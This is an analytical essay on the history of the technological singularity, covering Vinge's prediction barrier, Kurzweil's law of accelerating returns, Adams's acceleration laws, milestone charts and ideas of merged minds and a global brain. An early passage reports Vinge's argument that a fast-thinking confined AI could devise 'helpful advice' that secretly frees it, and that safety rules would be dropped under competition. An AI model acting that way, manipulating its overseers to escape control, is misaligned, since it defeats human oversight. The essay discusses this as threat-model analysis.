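In the 1993 paper, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity." A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, in a dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind.

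Even a weakly superhuman mind could be hard to control. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. For every hour the jailers experienced, the prisoner would have about 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. But the prisoner's thoughts would still be human, so the jailers could follow any of them given enough time. Only strong superhumanity gives reason to think that people could never understand what was happening. Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which computers keep halving the time needed to double their own speed, would therefore not create Vinge's prediction barrier by itself.

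Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, accepted Vinge's point about the dog but used it against him. If speed alone cannot turn a dog's mind into a human one, it may not turn a human-level mind into a strongly superhuman one either. Human scientists had not worked out how to make minds better than their own. More expected weak superhumanity to follow easily from human-level AI, but thought getting from there to strong superhumanity might take decades or even centuries.

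### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a 1997 interview in which he said that under laws banning such advances, "the law passers and the abstainers will be the losers". He also did not think a government could speed up progress much with a crash program.

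Vinge used the same reasoning against plans to keep superhuman machines under control. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, had proposed confining them physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered the idea of physical confinement with his example of the fast-thinking prisoner. He believed that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would prefer the more able machine.

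This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is much weaker against a shared ban if every country could verify that the others were complying, because those that complied would not fall behind. Vinge gave no separate reason why such an agreement must fail. His own view of superhuman machines also weakens the argument. He criticized Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequence of the ultraintelligent machine, that it would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that builds the first one gains nothing lasting from it, and a government that understood this would have much less reason to race.

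Governments may race anyway, because they don't believe it or because they fear their rivals don't. In 1998, Vinge sketched a story in which two states run military programs to build a superhuman intellect, and each believes the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take very large risks. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event."

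Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible, but he did not regard it as certain. He also thought people could still influence how it began, as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted it might not be clear which push was right.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The prediction barrier can be tested in chess, where greater intelligence makes a player's moves harder to predict but the result more predictable. An amateur rated 800 points below a grandmaster cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the amateur can predict the result with confidence, because a player that much weaker is expected to score about one point in a hundred games under the rating system.

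But the amateur knows that the grandmaster wants to win, and the rules limit what either player can do. People might not know a superhuman mind's aims or everything it could do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's discussion, thought forecasters should start with its aims. People will create these minds and could choose their values, he argued, so forecasters should ask what the builders are likely to want. This works only if builders can reliably give a machine the aims they intend, which they still can't. Bostrom conceded that even if the aims were known, it might be hard to work out what sort of world would serve them best.

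Physics supports some predictions about what could happen after the singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction need not be certain, only better than treating every outcome as equally likely. No machine, however intelligent, is likely to send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity any measurable goal a human could state might be attainable, but in his reply he accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. These physical limits are reliable, but they are little help in predicting how anyone will live or what policies a government will adopt.

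People could predict more from selection and economics. If many superhuman minds compete, the ones that gather resources and multiply will come to outnumber the others, whatever they think about. Max More argued that a superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of slower partners, so it could not change the physical world overnight. Both arguments depend on there being many parties of comparable strength, so they would be much less useful for predicting the behavior of a single machine that had no rivals and could build whatever it needed.

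Vinge argued for the barrier mainly by analogy. A time traveler could bring Mark Twain to the present and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but no one could ever explain it to a goldfish. He thought people today would be like the goldfish if someone tried to explain the world after the singularity to them. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think in the abstract at all, whereas humans have general language and a science of minds, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction became impossible. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email debate, added that even insects deal with people quite well on their own terms, since butterflies keep away from us and lice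 and cockroaches thrive around us.

The analogy distinguishes being unable to predict the future from being unable to understand it, a difference that the phrase "prediction barrier" hides. Twain could not have foreseen the twenty-first century in any detail, but he could understand it once he was there. Failures of prediction like his are nothing new, but a world that people could not understand even while living in it and having it explained to them would be. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations, and mathematicians could then read those proofs and explain them to one another. For these results, they are in Twain's position rather than the goldfish's. This is only a small test of whether people can still understand, because a proof is meant to be checked step by step and today's systems may not be superhuman in Vinge's strong sense.

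In 1998, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. His intuition still favored the stronger claim, but he had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, with everything underneath supplying extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

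The modest claim is much easier to defend and more useful. As Bostrom noted, if people could know nothing about life after a singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring about a good one.

### Two parts of a black hole

Vinge's comparison with a black hole confuses the horizon with the singularity. The *Omni* column places the impenetrable region at the center, but the horizon hides the inside, and only from people who stay outside. A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics understood this last point. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, the friend accepts everything except the unintelligibility, which he says would not affect anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do.

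Observers outside a black hole's horizon can still measure its mass, electric charge and rotation, and from these calculate how it will affect the stars around it. A chess amateur who can predict the winner of a game but not the moves is in a similar position.

Some participants in the 1998 debate preferred to speak of a horizon. Vinge agreed that the word suited people who became more than human, but to him it suggested the sort of change that ordinary minds have always adapted to. He also liked "singularity" because it suggested a point at which a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. A better theory could take over at that point, as with the singularity in general relativity, so this meaning supports only the claim that people cannot understand the future by extending present trends, not the broader claim that they cannot understand it at all.

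### What a failed singularity would look like

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, about a future without a singularity. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. But he thought people could no more imagine events after it than a flatworm could imagine opera, so long-term planning made practical sense only if the singularity didn't happen.

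In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that the most plausible reason the singularity might not happen was that nobody would work out how to write the software. Large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Demand for better hardware would then fall because no one could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow down long before they reached any physical barrier. He imagined aging enthusiasts in 2040 still asking where the singularity was, and he called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

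Vinge sketched three long-term futures that might follow. In the first, the great powers return to mutually assured destruction and may end civilization in an afternoon. In the second, a golden age, the population declines gradually and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. In the third, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age, civilization goes through repeated disasters and recoveries. Since nobody knew how bad such disasters would be, he thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival.

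The Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived. AI companies in 2026 want more advanced chips than manufacturers can supply, the opposite of what Vinge described. Although he said that forecasting would soon become impossible, he made an impressive forecast in the 1998 replies by naming the sign that would distinguish the two futures. If programmers kept specifying exactly what every system should do, he would bet on failure. If they turned to methods that were less predictable and more like biology, a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described the way people describe animals. In 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the industry began to train its most capable systems instead of writing out their rules.

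The signs he listed in 1993 have a more mixed record. He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", and it has begun to do so. OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But AI reached the frontier of mathematics while people still did most cleaning, nursing and building, whereas he had implied that machines would take over the drudgery first and leave the best work to a shrinking elite. He also expected true technological unemployment, in which displaced workers would not simply find jobs in other industries, but this had not happened on a large scale by late 2026.

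Another of his signs was that ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, he said, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it took about eighteen months. The claim is hard to check because he gave no way of measuring it, and he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. His own idea is a counterexample, since about forty years passed between the *Omni* column and the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, which the British government held in 2023.

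Both of these signs would also appear in a world of fast but ordinary progress, which Vinge did not count as a singularity. His description of the event itself is more distinctive. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers, who would be adjusting a few parameters in a system whose predecessors had all been "catatonic" when it woke up. So far, AI has instead improved over many versions, each already useful, while companies and outside evaluators measured its abilities. Vinge's window runs until 2030, and a sudden jump could still come, but it would start from systems that already have substantial abilities.

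## Accelerating technology: Ray Kurzweil and the disputed long-run curves

Vinge reserved the word "singularity" for a world in which superhuman minds drive events, but other writers have used it for the accelerating pace of technological progress as a whole. They claim that progress keeps speeding up because each advance helps people make the next one. Better steel, for example, makes better machine tools possible, and these are used to make better engines and instruments. Ordinary people can do all of this, so the claim doesn't require a machine more intelligent than its makers, or anything to become infinite. It does require a way to measure progress as a whole, and nobody has found a good way to do that.

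### Henry Adams and the power of coal

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure acceleration. He estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, both because they burned more of it and because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. He checked this rate against steamships, noting that in 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a ship with engines of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

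Adams then extended the ten-year doubling to heat, chemistry, explosives and human thought. He had no figures for the eighteenth century, so he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and said the choice hardly mattered. He wrote that at the ten-year rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. World coal output has grown about tenfold since 1900, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied it several thousandfold.

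Five years later he tried a different rule, in an essay reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, like those of ice, water and steam, and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

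In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams among the overlooked forerunners of the singularity and report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This conflates two parts of Adams's essay. The straight line describes the strength of thought in the twentieth century. If that strength is 1,296 in the mechanical phase, it is the square of 1,296, about 1.7 million, in the next, and the jump looks vertical on a graph. The year 2025 is the later of the two dates Adams gives for the end.

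The square-root rule is also meaningless as a law of nature, because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 if the calculation is done in years. In months, it is the square root of 3,600, which is 60 months, or five years, so the electric phase would have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Even in years, repeated square roots approach one, not zero. The phases after 1921 would have lasted about two years, then a year and five months, and so on, and the series would never have ended because each phase would have lasted at least a year. Adams may not have minded, since he had written in 1904 that any other formula would do as well, and he left physicists to find the right one.

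### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, already known for machines that read printed text, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, the products of one stage help create the next, so the next comes sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which further speeds its progress.

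Progress in any particular technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. Kurzweil argued that a new technology then takes over and improves faster, so progress across the whole series keeps accelerating. His main example was computing, which had gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 twentieth-century machines, on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line bent upward, as the doubling time for speed per dollar fell from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

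This is a reasonable description of computing up to 2001. It is weaker as a law, because one S-curve does not guarantee that another will follow, or that the next will be steeper. Jet engines replaced propellers and made airliners much faster. Supersonic airliners followed, but airlines gave them up, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 of 1958.

Kurzweil nevertheless applied the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress in 2001 was double that of a decade earlier and expected it to keep doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives roughly this figure, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The difference matters far less than the question of what a "year of progress" is. One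 can count calculations per dollar, but there is no agreed way to add progress in vaccines to progress in search engines, and Kurzweil did not offer one.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's famous forecasts that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in a demanding version of Turing's conversation test by the end of 2029. He kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

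### Why Kurzweil's singularity is finite

The best-known champion of the word rejects its mathematical sense. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and that there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture" from a mathematical point of view. He worked this out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N the resources that people devote to computing. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power times resources:

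dW/dt = kNW,

where k is a constant. If N stays the same, W grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate also grows exponentially. If computing power doubles in a year and that doubling time halves every decade, the doubling time after a century is about eight and a half hours. The growth is super-exponential but not hyperbolic, because the doubling time never reaches zero.

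Kurzweil knew that raising W to a power above 1 would produce an infinity. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential.

Kurzweil used "the Singularity" to mean the "nearly vertical phase" of technology's exponential growth. But an exponential curve has no such phase, because where it starts to look vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil liked to tell the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. In his telling, little happens until the second half of the board. But each square, in either half, holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined.

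Kurzweil wrote that progress would "rupture our ability to follow it", by which he meant roughly that technology would change faster than people could learn. Learning a profession takes years, for example, so if its methods changed completely every few months, nobody could finish the training before it was out of date. He expected acceleration to continue past that point because scientists would by then have merged with their machines, becoming more intelligent and thinking faster. He therefore relied on superhuman minds to explain how the acceleration would continue, but not how it would start.

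The appendix also contains a formula that can be checked against later hardware. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines and projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, in about 2023. For 2025, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale that year for about $2,000, does roughly 10¹⁴ standard operations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is a thousandth of the formula's figure, and about ten years behind it. If the card is measured by the lowest-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, the delay is five or six years. So the second exponential, which separates Kurzweil's law from steady exponential growth, did not continue even in computing.

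Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has fared much better than the formula behind it. In 2026, AI systems are close enough to that level on intellectual work that his date looks like one of the better long-range forecasts about AI. Hardware improved more slowly than the formula predicted, but companies made up for this by spending far more on it and finding better algorithms.

### The chart of milestones

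Kurzweil drew a chart to show that the acceleration was older than computers. It runs from the origin of life through the first humans, writing and printing to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis changes the time by a factor of ten. The milestones fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

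A list of this kind can produce a straight line even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose that people have made one important invention every ten years for the last 100,000 years. A historian cannot list all 10,000 and remembers recent ones in finer detail, so the list might look like this:

| Invention | Years ago | Years until the next invention on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 |
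| B | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 900 |
| D | 100 | 90 |
| E | 10 | |

The gap after each invention is 90% of the time from that invention to the present, so the points form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though the actual pace never changed. One corner of the chart is also always empty, because the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time since that milestone.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, noticed in 2006 that a chart drawn this way points to the present whenever someone draws it. A historian in 1900 with an equally detailed memory of the nineteenth century would have found a line that ended in 1900. Taken literally, such a line contradicts Kurzweil's mathematics. If the gaps between milestones keep shrinking in proportion to the time left, infinitely many milestones happen before a finite date, the day someone drew the chart.

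Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory by plotting 15 lists that other people had made, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on which events mattered and when they happened, which made the line thicker, but the trend remained. Using other people's lists deals with that charge but not with the problem of memory, which all 15 lists share because people wrote them at about the same time.

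Much of Kurzweil's milestone data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected lists of milestones for a 2002 study. Modis measured the growth of complexity by the spacing of milestones and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. He accused Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2021 he added that, under the exponential trend, about five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet should have appeared in the previous twenty years, and that none had.

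Kurzweil generally answers such arguments by saying that an S-curve belongs to one technology and the next technology starts a new one. That is possible, but the chart can't confirm it, since the early parts of an exponential and an S-curve look almost the same. Modis's forecast shares the chart's weakness because it uses the same sort of lists. His count of missing milestones was a fairer test, though people usually recognize milestones only in hindsight. The AI systems of the 2020s now seem certain to appear on any future list, but they would count as one milestone, still fewer than five.

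Technology clearly changed more between 1826 and 2026 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age, but the chart can't show how much faster progress has become or whether it is still speeding up.

### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared the growth of several technologies with the research behind it. The eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cited comes from this paper. It means that chipmakers needed 18 times the research effort to keep improving chips at the same pace. For the American economy as a whole, the economists found that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

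These figures fit badly with Kurzweil's equation. If dW/dt = kNW, the percentage growth rate of W is proportional to the resources N. With 18 times the research effort, chips should have improved 18 times as fast, doubling in about 40 days instead of two years. The comparison is rough, because Kurzweil's N covers all the resources that go into computing and he measured speed per dollar, not transistors. But those differences are far too small to explain the mismatch. His equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find, an effect that in chips offset all the extra research effort.

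Kurzweil can reply that his law always included growing resources and that chips did keep improving. Both points are true, but the share of people in rich countries who do research cannot double every 13 years for long, so machines would soon have to take over the research for the law to hold.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a related argument in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They used the term "complexity brake" for the way progress in understanding a natural system such as the brain slows as scientists learn more, because going further requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They argued that faster computers alone would not create human-level AI, because someone had to write the software, and that required a deep understanding of how people think. They also objected to calling past trends a law, since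 trends hold only until they stop. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He compared his law with the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The overall trend in technology, he argued, may likewise be regular even though individual projects are not. He thought Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. The genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and only part of that describes the brain, so the brain's design must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. He also argued that software was improving, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for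 a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000.

The analogy with gases is poor. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that behave alike, whereas the history of computing contains only five major technologies. The argument from the genome is better, though it ignores how much a brain takes in from its surroundings as it grows. Kurzweil was right about software, and this is clearer in 2026 than it was in 2011, because companies trained today's AI systems without first understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves identified a real difficulty in neuroscience, but AI developers did not have to solve it. Kurzweil had also expected the software of intelligence to come largely from studying the brain, so neither side foresaw how AI would develop.

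### Costs and chips in 2026

Figures for AI are changing faster than those for any other technology today. David Roodman, who had earlier fitted a hyperbola to world output, now measures the cost for an AI to reach a given score on a test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

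The rate of decline depends on the subject and on when the measurement starts. Roodman and Bye found falls of 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

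Even if the figure is accurate, a steady 13-fold annual fall is exponential. The cost halves about every three months, which is very fast, but the fall would be accelerating only if that interval were shrinking. Roodman and Bye's less detailed evidence suggests that the rate has been about the same since 2021. These figures also measure the cost of matching what earlier models had already achieved. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the tests had stayed level or risen, presumably because the newest models do more work on each question.

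The growth of AI computing power has slowed. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased demand for chips, it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes these estimates, sees signs of a further slowdown but says it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between two generations of chips. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year against 2.6-fold for computing power, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Neither measure shows a growth rate that rises year after year.

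The best recent evidence for acceleration, METR's assessment of Anthropic, concerns AI research at a single company, whereas Kurzweil's claim is about everything.

### One fast field and all the others

Other technologies have improved at very different speeds. In Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has fallen 4 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as that of computing power, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century before 1973. If these are compound rates, batteries became about 13% cheaper each year and electricity less than 5%. These are all famous successes, and a fair sample would also include housing, education and air travel, where progress has been slow or hard to find.

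Growth in some important measures has slowed. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about 21 years between 1900 and 1950, by about 9 in the next half century and by about 2 since. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of progress that doubles every decade, unless progress has moved almost entirely into things that don't lengthen lives.

Kurzweil would answer that computing spreads to other fields, because once people can treat a problem in biology or engineering as a problem of information, progress on it begins to match the pace of computers. This has happened in some areas. AI now forecasts the paths of hurricanes better than older methods do, and it predicts the shapes of proteins that once took laboratories months to determine. But faster prediction speeds up a whole field only if prediction was holding it back, and new drugs still need trials in patients.

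Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, doubted that current methods could expand knowledge at all, arguing that no model can learn from data missing from its training set. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, at least where a system can check new results by reasoning. In medicine or materials, the missing data often have to come from experiments, so Erden's point still has some force there. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecasts that the physical side of research will advance less than the digital side by 2030, but adds that this gap will give people a strong reason to speed up the physical work.

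Even within AI, test scores overstate how quickly useful work is becoming cheaper. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. General acceleration should be measurable in each field's own units. For example, drugs would reach patients in fewer years, the yearly improvement in batteries would keep growing, or houses would take fewer hours to build. So far, the clearest speed-up is in AI software.

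## Change in the organism: enhanced humans, merged minds and the global brain

Kurzweil forecasts that people will merge with their machines, which would make the people of 2045 a different kind of being from the people of 2005, however fast or slowly technology is improving by then. Writers who use "singularity" for such a change describe two possibilities. Individual humans might alter their bodies or add machinery to their brains, or many individuals might become parts of one larger thing, as cells once became parts of animals. Either could happen without the other. A woman with a memory implant could live as independently as her neighbours, and ants formed colonies that biologists treat as single organisms without any one ant becoming more intelligent.

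### Amplifying a single mind

Intelligence amplification ranges from better search engines to brain surgery. Vinge thought any improvement in people's ability to find or share information was in some sense an improvement on natural intelligence. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, and software that would let a team work as a "combination organism". Of the projects he discussed, he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

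Chess players tried his idea, and the results are discouraging for amplification in the long run. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer help in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an open online tournament in which grandmasters also used programs, apparently because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. But the programs kept improving, and the best now play so well that a human partner adds little or nothing.

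Vinge also wanted direct links to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients greatly. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a channel on top of the existing senses would be much harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

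Brain-computer links can now restore some lost abilities. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, about 40% of the pace of ordinary conversation. Healthy people may have less to gain. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether typing or playing a video game, although their eyes take in far more. If thinking is the slow part, a faster connection won't help much unless the machine takes over some of the thinking.

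In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its neurons to computers outside. The machine part of a person's thinking would improve every year while the biological part stayed the same, until machines did nearly all of the thinking. He regards the result as still human because humans have always extended their own abilities. Nobody has built such a robot, and today's implants mostly read signals from small patches of the brain.

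The forecast also has a problem that better engineering wouldn't solve. If a person's intelligence grew a billionfold while the brain stayed the same, the brain would contribute about a billionth of the total, and disconnecting it would make no noticeable difference to what the person could do. The merger would then look more like a slow replacement, as in chess.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, since people would take part in the change. After going through his list of projects, he was no longer sure. An early reader of his paper pointed out that amplifying a few people would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

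### Whether a growing mind is still the same one

Vinge thought that even if amplification worked and people no longer died of old age, a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating itself, like a loop of tape. To go on living, it would have to grow. But once it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

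He thought the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more. The trouble is that the original would be a very small part of it. If someone spends 80 years as an ordinary human and the next 100,000 as a growing mind, the human years make up less than 0.1% of the life.

The account of survival in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) fits this case well. A woman of 70 may remember almost nothing of being 7, but she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 30. Overlapping links like these, made of memories, intentions and character traits, connect her to the child. A mind that grows gradually keeps such a chain, so in this sense it is the same person throughout. But few direct links remain between the two ends, and Parfit thought the direct links mattered more. On this view, someone alive today could become Vinge's vast mind and still have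 little reason to look forward to it.

Copying raises a different problem. If a machine makes two perfect copies of a man and destroys the original, the copies are two people, since one can sleep while the other eats breakfast. They can't both be the original, and neither has a better claim to be him. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Kurzweil was less certain. He would not agree to die just because a copy of him existed, but replacing his brain a small piece at a time seemed harmless to him, even though both procedures would produce the same machine. He leaned towards the view that a person is a pattern that persists while its matter changes, as a river persists while its water changes.

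Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit them, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate very little. He wondered whether people might one day distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

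Evidence from brain surgery gives this suggestion some support. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. After surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, each half can, in some experiments, respond to things shown only to it. If bandwidth makes the two halves one mind, the number of minds in a group could be a matter of degree. Laws that give each person one vote or one prison sentence would then need a new way to count people.

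### The noosphere, Metaman and the global brain

Some writers thought that society was becoming a single being long before anyone could connect brains. In the nineteenth century, the British philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) write in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that the comparison later fell largely into disrepute but has returned in the last two decades. Von Foerster similarly treated humanity as a single player against nature, but only as a way to build a model.

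Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the idea its most ambitious form. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described the noosphere, a layer of thought around the earth that had grown out of the layer of living things. He argued that because the earth is round and finite, people would crowd together and their minds would converge until they united at what he called the Omega Point. He insisted that this union would make each person more fully an individual rather than dissolve everyone into a mass. He gave no way to measure whether the Omega Point was getting closer.

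Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, wanted a definition that applied to both cells and societies. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he defined a metasystem transition as the joining of several systems of the same kind under a new system that controls them. One example is a nervous system that coordinates simple reflexes, and a later one is human thought, which controls how an animal associates one thing with another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biological Evolution*, from a project that Turchin helped found, lists the first life, complex cells, multicellular organisms and sexual reproduction as other examples. Turchin expected the next transition to integrate people, perhaps by linking their nervous systems. His definition is clear about structure, but so broad that several regiments placed under a common general staff would seem to meet it.

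The biophysicist Gregory Stock thought the new organism already existed. In *Metaman* (1993), he gave that name to humanity together with its machines, crops and domestic animals, and compared trade to the circulation of the blood. The Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen, who worked with Turchin, concentrated on the organism's nervous system. In the 1990s, he and Johan Bollen proposed that the World Wide Web should strengthen a link each time people used it and add shortcuts between pages visited in succession. This resembles the rule Donald Hebb had suggested for neurons, on which Good based his theory of the brain. Bollen and Heylighen tested the method on a network of 150 common English nouns, initially linked at random. As visitors clicked from word to word, the strongest links came to join words with related meanings.

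In 2012, Heylighen responded to Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion. He argued that a mind cannot become superhuman by itself, because intelligence depends on rich contact with the world. He thought superhuman intelligence would have to grow out of a network of people and machines, which he called the global brain.

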